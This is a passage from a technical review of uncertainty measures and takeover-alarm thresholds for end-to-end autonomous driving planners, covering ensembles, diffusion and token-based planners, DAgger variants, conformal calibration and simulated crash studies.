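On roundabouts, the worst-case planner succeeded in 42% of runs and the single-model planner in 20%, with standard errors of about 6 and 9 percentage points. The most informative result is probably in the second row. That planner also uses an ensemble, but it picks the path with the highest score from any one model, and it did worse on roundabouts than the single-model planner. So having several networks was not enough, and the gain came from avoiding paths that some models scored badly. Whether to use the lowest score or the average remains open, because those two versions differed little compared with their standard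 errors.

Better perception would not have solved the problem. One rival planner that received the exact state of the simulated world instead of sensor data still failed every roundabout run. The single-model planner had succeeded almost every time in a second town with familiar kinds of road.

The worst-case planner also did better than the single model on real recordings, though by a smaller margin. On the Boston part of nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives, its path was on average 3.29 metres from the path the recorded vehicle took, compared with 3.64 metres for the single model. The scenes were not chosen for being unfamiliar, and the planner did not control a car.

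### Fifty crashes, four seconds before impact

Even the best of these planners failed on more than half of its roundabout runs, so they still need an alarm. Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and measured that method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was useful for detecting these crashes. The single model's signal was the negative log-likelihood of its own path, which is high when the model assigns a low likelihood to an expert taking that path. This signal could not detect the crashes. Like the softmax confidence of a steering classifier, it comes from one network's assessment of its own output.

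Each signal was measured on its own method's crashes, so the two were not compared on the same scenes. The ensemble's 50 crashes are also a selected group, because cautious planning had already avoided others. Crashes alone can't give a false alarm rate. A single reading at four seconds also can't distinguish a variance that has just risen from one that has been high for the past minute, a difference that would matter a great deal to a driver.

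### Asking the driver and learning from the answer

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of the planner, uses the variance to decide when to query an expert. At each planning step, it finds its best path and calculates the variance of that path's log-likelihood. If the variance is below a threshold, the car follows the path. If it is above, the car follows a path that an expert supplies for the current scene, and AdaRIP stores the scene with the expert's path and updates its models. This resembles DAgger, except that AdaRIP queries the expert only when the variance is high. The threshold is set on separate data so that a chosen share of failures goes undetected, whatever false alarm rate results.

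On the tasks that had gone worst, the success rate rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations. But the expert was CARLA's autopilot, the same program that had driven the training runs. It was never distracted, and its path was available within the same planning step. The experiment is good evidence that high variance identifies scenes worth learning from, but it does not show whether a person could have taken over in those scenes. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains a newer type of driving model on takeovers, also uses a program in place of a human driver. That program is rule-based and has full access to the simulator's data. It was chosen because it behaves consistently and can supply many demonstrations.

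Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP, which learns during the drive, can forget what it learned earlier and needs many demonstrations. An update can also make the threshold unreliable, because the updated models may give a different variance for the same scene. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, faced a similar problem with simulated robot arms that store an expert's corrections for later use, and they recalibrated the threshold on fresh trials after every update. That is easy enough in a simulator, but a car that learns from its owner's takeovers would need another source of trials.

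### Planners that sample paths

Robust imitative planning requires several trained networks, but many recent planners can produce any number of different paths with a single network. In a diffusion planner, the network learns during training to remove noise added to recorded paths. On the road, it starts from pure random noise and turns it into a path in a few steps (*DriveFine*, 2026). Different starting noise can lead to a different path.

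*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner of this type for CARLA that generates 128 paths for every camera frame, each with eight positions a quarter of a second apart. Because a graphics processor can handle all the paths in parallel, the planner still ran at 29 frames per second, compared with 33 for the planner it was based on.

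They reduced the 128 paths to one number, the variance of the speeds that the paths imply. They calculated each speed from two positions half a second apart on the path. If the variance exceeded a threshold, the target speed became zero and the car braked. They left direction out of the measure, partly because route markers in CARLA already determine which way the car should go.

Looking only a short distance ahead also avoids a misleading source of spread. The planner receives the position of the next route marker but no route information beyond it. When a path extends past the marker, the 128 versions therefore spread widely to the sides, for reasons that have little to do with danger.

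The team tested the braking rule on two sets of routes. The LAV routes are in towns that were not in the training data, while the Longest6 routes are in towns from the training data but have denser traffic. The driving score measures how much of the route the car completes, with penalties for crashes and running red lights.

| Test | Braking rule | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km |
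|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | none | 76.4 | 0.37 |
| LAV | variance above 0.4 | 78.1 | 0.32 |
| Longest6 | none | 62.6 | 1.10 |
| Longest6 | variance above 0.4 | 61.9 | 1.02 |

The 1.7-point gain on LAV is small compared with the standard deviations of four to five points. On Longest6, the score fell slightly because more runs timed out. A threshold of 0.3, which makes the car brake more often, gave 1.11 collisions per kilometre on Longest6, no better than having no rule.

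The paper's own frame count gives further reason for doubt. Wintel and colleagues report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on Longest6, which is at most seven frames. The routes total about 54 kilometres, so the drop from 1.10 to 1.02 collisions per kilometre means roughly four fewer collisions. It is hard to see how braking in seven frames could prevent four collisions, so either the percentage is wrong or most of the drop is due to chance.

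The team checked whether the car benefited simply from driving more slowly. On LAV, lowering the car's speed by a fixed amount raised the driving score about as much as the rule did, but with more timeouts. They conclude that the rule is more likely to make the car brake in potentially dangerous situations.

They also looked at the 100 moments with the highest variance in one pass through Longest6. Other road users were involved in 83 of them. Seven of the 100 included a collision, and nine more showed unsafe driving, such as cutting across traffic. If all 16 count as correct alarms, an alarm at these moments would have a precision of 16%.

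Low precision is to be expected if much of the variance is aleatoric. All 128 paths come from one network, so the method is not a deep ensemble, although the team calls it "ensemble diffusion". The spread of the paths reflects how much the expert's driving varied in similar scenes, as far as the network has learned it. Wintel and colleagues say that variance alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and that their planner failed to predict some dangerous situations. Training several diffusion planners and comparing their distributions would get closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty, but would take several times as much computation.

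### Paths generated as tokens

A vision-language-action model is a language model extended to take in images and output actions. Many driving models of this kind generate a path the way a chatbot generates text, one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The network calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary before it picks one, so these probabilities can be used to measure uncertainty without extra passes through the network.

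*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots, gives the two usual measures of uncertainty. The negative log-likelihood is −log p, where p is the probability of the token the model generated. Token entropy is calculated in the same way as the entropy for steering classes, but summed over the vocabulary. An action usually takes several tokens, so each measure has two versions, the average over the tokens and the maximum.

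Averaging entropy over all the tokens in a path can hide a big decision. Suppose a path takes 16 tokens, two coordinates for each of eight positions, and the model is evenly split between waiting and going. The first token determines which it does, and the other 15 are then nearly certain. The entropy of the first token is 0.69, but the average is only 0.04. If one token represented the whole manoeuvre, the average and the largest value would both be 0.69. According to *AnchorVLA* (2026), most driving models build their tokens from waypoints or coordinates, while its own tokens each represent a complete short movement. Entropies from models with different vocabularies are therefore not comparable.

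Large vocabularies of ready-made paths cause the opposite problem. VADv2, a planner that Wintel and colleagues discuss, assigns a probability to each of 4,096 paths. If it splits the probability evenly between two paths a few centimetres apart, the entropy is 0.69, the same as for a real choice between waiting and going. *SAFE* (2025), another robot study, measures cluster entropy by grouping similar actions before calculating the entropy.

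A more basic limit is that all these probabilities come from one network, so mutual information cannot be calculated from disagreement between models. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) describes token measures as capturing the model's internal uncertainty, not noise from the environment. This is only partly right for a model that imitates people. If human drivers make different choices at the same junction, a well-trained model will copy that variety, so its token entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

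Entropy may still be informative if it stays high. In *AdaNav* (2025), a study of agents that navigate by following natural-language instructions, failed runs had high entropy for long stretches, but short peaks were about as high in successful runs as in failed ones. If driving is similar, an alarm would have to average entropy over some period, which would reduce its lead time.

### Comparing the path with the stated reason

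Some driving models write a short explanation before they output a path, which allows a check without probabilities. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. The model might write that the car should slow down for a red light, then output a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The team collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from simulated drives through reconstructions of real scenes. They judged by hand whether each explanation was reliable, whether the path did what the explanation said, and whether the path was safe.

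A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 paths that matched. An alarm that sounded at every mismatch would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and sounded falsely for 19 of the 91 safe ones, a false positive rate of 21%. The team chose scenes for variety, so the rate on ordinary roads could be quite different.

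Those figures rely on human judgement of what counts as a mismatch. The automatic version uses a language model as the judge. Yu and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with the human labels by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Four judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when given only the raw coordinates of the path, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when also given its position relative to the lanes. The lane information prevents the judge from mistaking a car that follows a bend in its lane for one that is changing lanes, since their raw coordinates look alike.

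In a moving car, nobody would first filter out the unreliable explanations, which were common in the harder manoeuvres. For keeping in lane, 61 of 75 explanations were reliable, but for lane changes only 16 of 42 were. When an explanation is wrong, a path that matches it may be dangerous.

### Learning to predict the error

Engineers can also train a second network to predict the first network's error instead of measuring disagreement. Liu and colleagues did this for their robot arms. They trained a small network to use the model's internal features to estimate how far the model's action was from the expert's. When the estimate was above a threshold, an expert program supplied the action. They compared this estimator with action entropy, using the same procedure to set both thresholds.

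| When the arm asked for help | Tasks completed | Share of decisions with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When action entropy was high | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When the learned estimate was high | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Using the learned estimator led to more completed tasks and fewer requests than using entropy. Entropy worked better than making requests at random, though some of that gain may have come from more frequent requests. These were simulated table-top tasks, and the result may not carry over to driving, where a person who had to make half of the decisions would effectively be driving the car.

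RiskMonitor, which its Swedish developers first named CATPlan in 2025, applies the same approach to driving. Engineers often train end-to-end planners with a collision loss, a penalty for planned paths that would hit other road users. RiskMonitor is a small added network that learns to predict this penalty from the planner's internal features representing the plan and the movement of other road users. The true penalty is unknown during a drive, so the prediction serves as an estimate of collision risk. The developers tested it on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that recreates dangerous situations with images rendered from real recordings.

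RiskMonitor and Monte Carlo dropout can give opposite results in the same scene. When the car is behind the parked van, dropout may produce some paths that wait and some that pass, which makes the spread large. A good risk estimate would stay low as long as the chosen path is clear. In another scene, a cyclist is about to cross, and every dropout sample gives the same path through the cyclist's route. The spread is then close to zero, but the risk estimate can still be high if the planner's features include the cyclist's movement. A learned estimate also needs only one pass through a small network, whereas dropout needs many passes through part or all of the planner.

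The drawback is that the estimator, unlike dropout and ensembles, needs examples of failure to learn from. A planner that imitates careful driving will seldom plan a collision on familiar roads, so the estimator's training data may contain few large penalties. On an unfamiliar road, the risk estimate is itself a neural network's guess. RiskMonitor also depends on the features of the planner it checks. If the planner's image layers miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, the path may lead straight towards that pedestrian while the estimated risk stays low. Separately trained planners might also miss the pedestrian, but if even one did not, its path would differ from the others.

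## The rule that decides when to hand over

An uncertainty score changes with every camera image, and a takeover system usually decides when to hand over by comparing the score with a threshold. Scores from different networks are on different scales, so engineers need data from each network to set its threshold.

### Thresholds from recorded crashes

With recordings of crashes, engineers can label the stretches of driving that led to a crash, draw the ROC curve and use it to choose a threshold, such as the one that catches the most crashes within a tolerable false positive rate. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead picks the threshold with the highest F1 score on labelled data.

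Which threshold looks best depends on how researchers label the crashes. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) counted an alarm as a hit only if it sounded in a three-second stretch that ended more than four seconds before the crash, so an alarm one second before impact did not count. Without such a rule, the best-scoring threshold may be one that triggers the alarm reliably but too late.

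Crashes are harder to obtain. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues could not use public driving recordings, which contain none, so they produced crashes in a simulator by adding darkness, rain, snow and fog. A threshold chosen on simulated crashes suits the kinds of crash that were simulated and may not suit others.

### Thresholds from normal driving

The same team's monitor, SelfOracle, needs no crashes to set its threshold. Its score does not come from the driving policy. A second network, called an autoencoder, learns to compress camera images and rebuild them, and the score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Images unlike the training data tend to rebuild badly. The method for setting the threshold works with other scores too, and Grewal and colleagues later applied it to dropout and ensemble variance:

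1. Drive in normal conditions and record the scores.
2. Fit a smooth curve to their distribution.
3. Choose a tolerable false alarm rate ε, and set the threshold at the value that only a share ε of the curve exceeds.

The curve is a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values and has a long tail to the right:

f(x) = β^α / Γ(α) × x^(α−1) × e^(−βx)

Here α sets the shape, β sets the scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. Fitting the curve means finding the α and β that make the recorded scores most probable. On one set of recordings, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues got α = 15 and β = 392, which gives an average score of 15/392, or about 0.038. The 0.99 quantile of this curve, the value that 99% of scores stay below, is about 0.065.

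Grewal and colleagues divided each drive into short windows, kept the highest score in each, and tried quantiles from 0.95 to 0.99999. An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows, so the expected number of false alarms per hour is 3,600 × (1 − quantile):

| Quantile | False alarms per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 180 | 20 seconds |
| 0.99 | 36 | 100 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.6 | 17 minutes |
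| 0.9999 | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.99999 | 0.036 | 28 hours |

If high scores come in runs, a driver would notice fewer alarms than there are high-scoring windows, because ten bad seconds in a row are ten windows but only one interruption. Even so, the 0.99 quantile is far too loose for a car. Somebody who drives for an hour a day would need the 0.99999 quantile to reduce false alarms to about one a month.

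The strictest thresholds depend heavily on the assumed curve. In the example above, the 0.99999 quantile is about 0.096, so a threshold only about 50% higher than the 0.99 quantile is supposed to cut false alarms by a factor of a thousand. Checking this directly would take several times 28 hours of normal driving. Grewal and colleagues' whole evaluation set, crashes included, had about 381,000 images, or about ten hours at ten frames a second. Their highest threshold therefore lies beyond anything they recorded and comes only from the Gamma formula.

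A Gamma curve is a reasonable choice for SelfOracle's scores because the sum of squared pixel errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution if each pixel's error follows a bell curve. This reasoning doesn't apply to the highest ensemble variance in a one-second window, where the Gamma curve is just a convenient shape. The fitting procedure also treats scores as independent, although neighbouring frames of a drive are nearly identical.

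### When normal conditions change

The expected false alarm rate holds only for driving like that in the recordings. Suppose engineers fit the curve in sunshine, and rain then raises every score by 30% without making the car drive worse. With the example curve, about 12% of windows would exceed the old 0.99 quantile, and false alarms would rise from 36 an hour to about 440. At the 0.99999 quantile, they would rise from one in 28 hours to about six an hour. The stricter threshold still gives fewer false alarms, but its rate grows by a much larger factor because the shift moves scores past a point that almost none used to reach.

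SelfOracle's results follow the same pattern. The figures below are for its best-known version. "Changed conditions" means simulated weather and darkness in stretches where no crash followed.

| Intended false alarm rate | Rate in normal conditions | Rate in changed conditions | Crashes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues regard the increase as moderate because it is only a few percentage points, but it looks much worse as a ratio. At the 1% setting, the rate rose more than twentyfold.

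Raising the threshold further helps little, because it also removes correct alarms. *DeepGuard* (2021), which also used autoencoders, found the 1% setting useless because it caught almost nothing. Other kinds of monitor also raise false alarms on harmless changes. *MarMot* (2023) alters the camera image, such as by flipping or blurring it, and checks whether the driving network's output changes as it should. Under one group of anomalies that caused no failure, its checks had false positive rates of 11% to 44%, compared with 16% and 20% for SelfOracle.

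Whether these alarms are false depends on their purpose. An alarm in fog is correct if it is meant to report unfamiliar conditions, but if it is meant to make a person take the wheel, it causes a needless takeover whenever the policy would have handled the fog.

One response is to retrain the monitor on the new conditions. Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, did this with field data and cut the false positive rate by a large margin. In a 2021 follow-up, Stocco retrained the monitor on scenes where it had raised an alarm although a separate measure of driving quality was good. Without the check on driving quality, the monitor could learn to treat snow as normal while the policy still could not drive in it.

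Retraining may recover only part of a detector's lost performance. Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, report that a real software update reduced their detector's F1 score to 0.52 and that retraining raised it to 0.65. Retraining also takes time, and *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending alarms until it is complete. That may suit a factory machine, but a car would have no alarm in the first snow of winter, when the policy is least prepared.

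### Thresholds from an expert's interventions

A different line of work began with training driving policies. In the original DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the policy or the expert drives. The toss does not depend on how dangerous the situation is, so later versions replaced it with rules that were early forms of the takeover trigger.

SafeDAgger uses a small second network to predict whether the policy's steering is about to differ too much from the expert's. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) sets the limit at a squared difference of 0.0025 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. This is a difference of 0.05, or one twentieth of the way from straight ahead to full lock. Zhang and Cho chose this limit so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe.

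The rule was tested in TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program given the exact positions of the road and the other cars. A policy trained only on the expert's recordings drove badly alone, but with the safety network it completed all its laps. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of further training, the policy drove perfectly by itself.

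Those percentages are for an expert who takes over within a single frame, dozens of times a lap if necessary, which no person could do. In one run, Zhang and Cho had the safety network predict the steering difference a second ahead, and they report a similar trend, but a second is still little time for someone who has looked away.

**DropoutDAgger** compares the policy's dropout samples with the expert's action. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, let the policy act only if

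(number of samples within τ of the expert's action) / N ≥ p

where N is the number of samples and p the required share. This is nearly the same calculation as the Oxford group's real-time decision confidence, except that it centres on the expert's command instead of the policy's own. The rule can fail because the samples are widely spread or because they agree on the wrong action.

The driving test was very simple, with no road or traffic. The policy had to steer a simulated car out of a 100-metre-square room through a 20-metre exit using 100 noisy distance measurements, while the expert program knew the car's exact position. Across 50 runs, the policy and expert together scored as well as the expert alone, and the policy learned better than it did under a SafeDAgger-style rule.

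**EnsembleDAgger**, which the same three researchers proposed in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), separates the two reasons for handing over. The policy is an ensemble, and it keeps control only if both of these hold:

(average action − expert's action)² ≤ τ

variance of the ensemble's actions ≤ χ

The first condition limits disagreement with the expert, and the second limits what the paper calls doubt. Take three networks, with τ set to 4 and χ to 1 (in squared degrees), and an expert who steers at 3 degrees:

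| Networks' angles | Squared disagreement | Doubt | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°, 3°, 4° | 0 | 0.67 | Policy |
| −6°, 3°, 12° | 0 | 54 | Expert |
| 9°, 10°, 11° | 49 | 0.67 | Expert |

In the middle row, the average matches the expert's angle by luck. Menda and colleagues found that such lucky matches are common. On a simulated pendulum, the disagreement rule alone let the policy act in scattered states where its action happened to match the expert's, and some of those states were dangerous. The doubt rule kept the policy close to states in its training data. Menda and colleagues ran no driving experiment and gave no method for choosing τ or χ.

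On the road, the car doesn't have an expert's steering to compare with its own at every moment. That leaves only the doubt condition, which misses the case in the last row of the table, where the networks agree on the wrong angle. DropoutDAgger has the same limitation because its rule also needs the expert's action. SafeDAgger avoids it only by replacing the expert's action with a prediction.

**HG-DAgger** (for "human-gated") gives the decision to a human driver and uses that driver's behaviour to find the threshold. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the policy drive until the human thought it unsafe and took the wheel. The human kept control until pressing a button to return it. At each takeover, a program recorded the ensemble's doubt, which combines the variances of its steering and speed commands:

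doubt = √(steering variance² + speed variance²)

The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers. Kelly and colleagues ignored the earlier takeovers because they happened with less-trained versions of the policy.

The task was to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The policy received positions, speed and distances instead of camera images, so it was not fully end-to-end. When the team started the finished policy in simulation from states below the threshold, it had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. From states above the threshold, it had 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre. The threshold was also close to the best possible value for separating free road from obstacles in 40 random layouts.

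Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, ordinary DAgger had one collision and one departure, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. They give these results little statistical weight because each policy drove only about a kilometre.

This is the best evidence in the DAgger family that a threshold can separate safer states from riskier ones. But the team did not use the threshold as a live alarm, and as one it would miss many takeovers because it is an average of the doubt recorded at them. If the doubt at four takeovers was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.5 and the alarm would miss the first two. The doubt was also recorded when an attentive person was already taking over. A less attentive person would need an earlier alarm, when the doubt may have been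 even lower.

More recent work still hands over to an expert, but doesn't use uncertainty to decide when. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) runs an expert program alongside an end-to-end planner in CARLA. The expert takes over for two seconds whenever it predicts a collision or its steering differs from the planner's by more than 0.2. This works well for collecting training data in a simulator, where the expert has perfect information.

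### Smoothing the score

A single odd frame, such as a flash of sunlight, can push a score over the threshold. SelfOracle therefore compares the threshold with the average score over the last few frames, but averaging delays the response to a real rise. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the score jumps from 0.2 to 1.0. At ten frames a second, a ten-frame average reaches the threshold on the fifth high frame, 0.4 seconds after the first. A 30-frame average takes 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 39 metres.

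Another method is to wait for two high-uncertainty windows in a row, which delays the alarm by one second. At the 0.99 quantile, this would cut false alarms from 36 an hour to 0.36 if successive windows were independent. The actual reduction is smaller because whatever raises the uncertainty in one window is usually still in view in the next.

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. Its score is high when the situation is safe. The alarm starts when the score falls to the lower threshold and stops only when the score rises to the upper one, so fluctuations between the two don't turn the alarm on or off. In 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, hysteresis reduced the share of falsely flagged frames from 8.29% to 0.98%.

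At ten frames a second, that is a drop from about 1,490 flagged frames to about 176. Those 176 frames could be one false alarm lasting 18 seconds or dozens of short ones, which would be very different for a driver. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how much later the filtered alarm sounds. With hysteresis, the delay depends on how quickly the score falls. A sudden drop crosses both thresholds at once, but in a gradual decline the alarm doesn't sound until the score reaches the lower one.

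LSRE detects semantic risk rather than policy uncertainty. Its classifier learned from a vision-language model to recognise situations with special social rules, such as an ambulance approaching from behind or a stopped school bus. A policy could have low uncertainty about its path and still fail to give way to the ambulance. The filter would also work on an uncertainty score, though the improvement might differ in size.

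### Why most alarms are false

Even a good alarm is mostly wrong if failures are rare. With the best version of PilotNet, they came about once in five hours of motorway driving at 100 km/h. Suppose its alarm uses the 0.999 quantile and catches 94% of failures, which was the average for a five-network ensemble in Grewal and colleagues' simulator tests. In 100 hours of driving:

- the policy fails 20 times, and the alarm catches about 19 of these failures;
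- the alarm also sounds falsely 360 times.

Only 19 of 379 alarms (5%) are real. The same ensemble had an average precision of 78% in the simulator, where more than 250 failures occurred in about 70 short drives.

Whether 360 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. The total to minimise is

missed failures × cost of a missed failure + false alarms × cost of a needless takeover

Lowering the threshold to the 0.99 quantile would add 3,240 false alarms in the 100 hours. Even if it also caught the one remaining failure, the change would be worth making only if missing that failure would do more harm than 3,240 needless takeovers. That seems plausible for a fatal crash, but not for a wheel drifting over a lane marking.

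The same reasoning gives the best point on a ROC curve. It is where the slope of the curve equals

(cost of a needless takeover / cost of a missed failure) × (uneventful stretches / stretches before a failure)

A steep slope means a high threshold. The threshold should be lower when crashes do more harm and higher when they are rarer. Grewal and colleagues compared their monitors by the F3 score, a version of F1 that counts a missed failure as heavily as nine false alarms. On a real road, a missed failure probably does much more harm than nine false alarms, and failures are much rarer than in their tests. These differences have opposite effects on the threshold, so the one with the best F3 score could be too high or too low for a car.

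Two assumptions in the cost formula favour frequent alarms. The formula counts every failure the alarm catches as avoided, although the driver may not react in time. If only half the warnings helped, the extra false alarms above would be worthwhile only at a cost ratio of 6,480. The formula also counts the hundredth false alarm the same as the first, which is doubtful if drivers learn to ignore the sound.

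### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate and makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. Suppose engineers record 99 successful drives, note the highest score in each, and sort these 99 values. If they want at most 5% of successful drives to have a false alarm, they put the threshold at the 95th value. In general, for n drives and an acceptable rate a, it is the value at position

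(n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

The successful drives, including the next one, are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. In that case, the next drive's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

This method can't extrapolate as a Gamma fit can, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 successful drives. The guarantee applies per drive, so its practical value depends on drive length. A 5% rate means up to three false alarms an hour for one-minute drives, but up to one every 20 hours for one-hour drives. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses a refined version for robots, in which the threshold changes during a task to match the usual score at each stage.

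An alarm that never sounds would satisfy this guarantee, so to limit missed failures, engineers have to calibrate on failures instead. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person marks the states in which a robot has gone wrong, and the alarm sounds whenever the robot comes within a certain distance of a marked state. The method sets that distance so that the alarm misses at most a chosen share of the errors a person would flag. AdaRIP's threshold has a similar aim. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) tested this kind of guarantee with ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and 500 test runs, and the measured miss rate stayed below the promised limit. An alarm that always sounds would also meet this limit on misses, and *Learning Robot Safety* notes that a lower miss rate can mean more false alarms.

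Successive moments in one drive are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which is about when a robot should ask a person for help, therefore calibrates on whole sequences. The robot safety study calibrates on single moments but requires the marked errors to be independent of one another, which would rule out using fifty errors from the same bend on one afternoon.

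*SafePath* (2025) has a language model propose paths for a car and builds a set that contains the correct path with a chosen probability. If the paths in the set are similar enough, the system picks the one with the lowest estimated collision risk. Otherwise, it hands the decision to a person. With the similarity setting used in most of the experiments, the system never handed over. The probability applies to the whole set, so it does not guarantee that the path the system picks is correct.

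Distribution shift is the most serious difficulty for a takeover alarm. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measured its effect on nuScenes, using a simple predictor that assumes road users keep a constant velocity. The method draws a circle around each predicted end point, and the circle should contain the true end point 90% of the time. After calibration on straight driving, the circles contained the true end point in only 66.9% of turns, whereas moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors. Engineers may therefore not know in advance which changes in driving conditions will break the guarantee for a given score.

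When a guarantee that limits false alarms breaks down on an unfamiliar road, the alarm sounds more often than promised, which is annoying but may be appropriate. A guarantee that limits missed failures breaks down when the car fails in a way that was absent from the calibration data, and the alarm may not sound.

The alarm itself can also cause a distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that when a vehicle starts acting on its uncertainty, other road users adjust to its new behaviour, and the earlier calibration no longer fits. For instance, if a car brakes at every alarm, the drivers behind it may leave more room or overtake, and recordings from before the alarm was fitted do not contain these reactions. The paper proposes repeatedly recalibrating and redeploying until the behaviour settles.

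## Whether uncertainty rises before a simulated crash

Even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if the uncertainty score doesn't rise until the car is leaving the road. Simulators let researchers test when the score rises, because a simulated car can crash hundreds of times while a program records the policy's uncertainty in every frame. Several such tests have found higher uncertainty in the seconds before a crash than in normal driving. This could be because uncertainty rises as the policy begins to fail, or because it had already been high for minutes in conditions such as snow.

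### Crashes at 15 mph

Michelmore and colleagues ran their 2018 study in the Udacity simulator, where a car drives alone around a closed track. They trained their two versions of PilotNet, one with a single steering output and one with 200 steering classes, on about 20,000 images and their mirror images. The car drove at about 15 mph, or 6.7 metres a second. The simulator sent about six frames a second, and a desktop computer could keep up while running all 128 dropout passes on each frame.

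Neither network drove well. Both steered jerkily, and the single-output version crashed about twice a lap, compared with about once or less for the classification version.

One test used 200 images from recorded driving, with no crashes. The team picked the images at random from recordings held out of training. On each image they drew the network's steering direction as a straight line, about as long as three seconds of travel, and marked the image "unsafe" if the line left the road. For telling unsafe images from safe ones, the area under the ROC curve was 0.64 using the variance of the single-output network and 0.77 using the mutual information of the classification network. An area of 0.77 means that a randomly chosen unsafe image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen safe one 77% of the time. At the threshold the team chose, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe images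 and 28% of the safe ones.

Extending the car's present direction in a straight line for 20 metres is a crude way to judge steering, because on a bend the line will leave the road even when the car is steering correctly. Some "unsafe" images may therefore just show bends, where uncertainty could be higher for other reasons. The team also briefly tried a curved line, but the results are for the straight one.

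In the other test, the network drove until it crashed. The team compared its uncertainty one to six seconds before the crash with readings taken before ordinary moments of driving. Mutual information separated the two groups best three seconds ahead, when a threshold of 0.501 flagged 73% of the readings before crashes and 28% of the others.

A reading above this threshold multiplies the odds of a crash three seconds later by 73/28, or about 2.6. That is informative, but it doesn't help much when crashes are rare. If one moment in 1,000 comes three seconds before a crash, about one alarm in 380 is correct. The 73% is probably slightly too high, because the team used the same recordings to choose the threshold and the three-second interval and to measure the result. They don't report how many crashes they recorded.

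They do give details of the first five:

| Crash | First time above the threshold | Clearest peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before |
| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before |
| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before |

Michelmore and colleagues concluded that the time from the highest peak to the crash, about three seconds, could be enough to take action.

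### How often this would happen by chance

A program in a moving car can't use the peak, because a peak can only be recognised once it has passed. In the fourth crash, mutual information first crossed the threshold 6.5 seconds before impact but reached its clearest peak more than five seconds later. A program that waited for the score to fall again to confirm the peak would have had less than 1.2 seconds left before impact.

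A live alarm would have to use the first crossing. Those times look impressive, since four of the five are between 6.5 and 7.5 seconds. But the threshold also flags 28% of ordinary moments. Suppose the uncertainty had nothing to do with crashes, and each of the seven seconds before impact had an independent 28% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm would be

1 − 0.72⁷ = 0.90

So a useless signal would cross the threshold before 90% of crashes, and before five out of five crashes 59% of the time. It would also tend to cross early in the period, because the first of several chance crossings usually comes near the start. The paper doesn't state which of its two thresholds the table uses, but both had a false positive rate of 28%.

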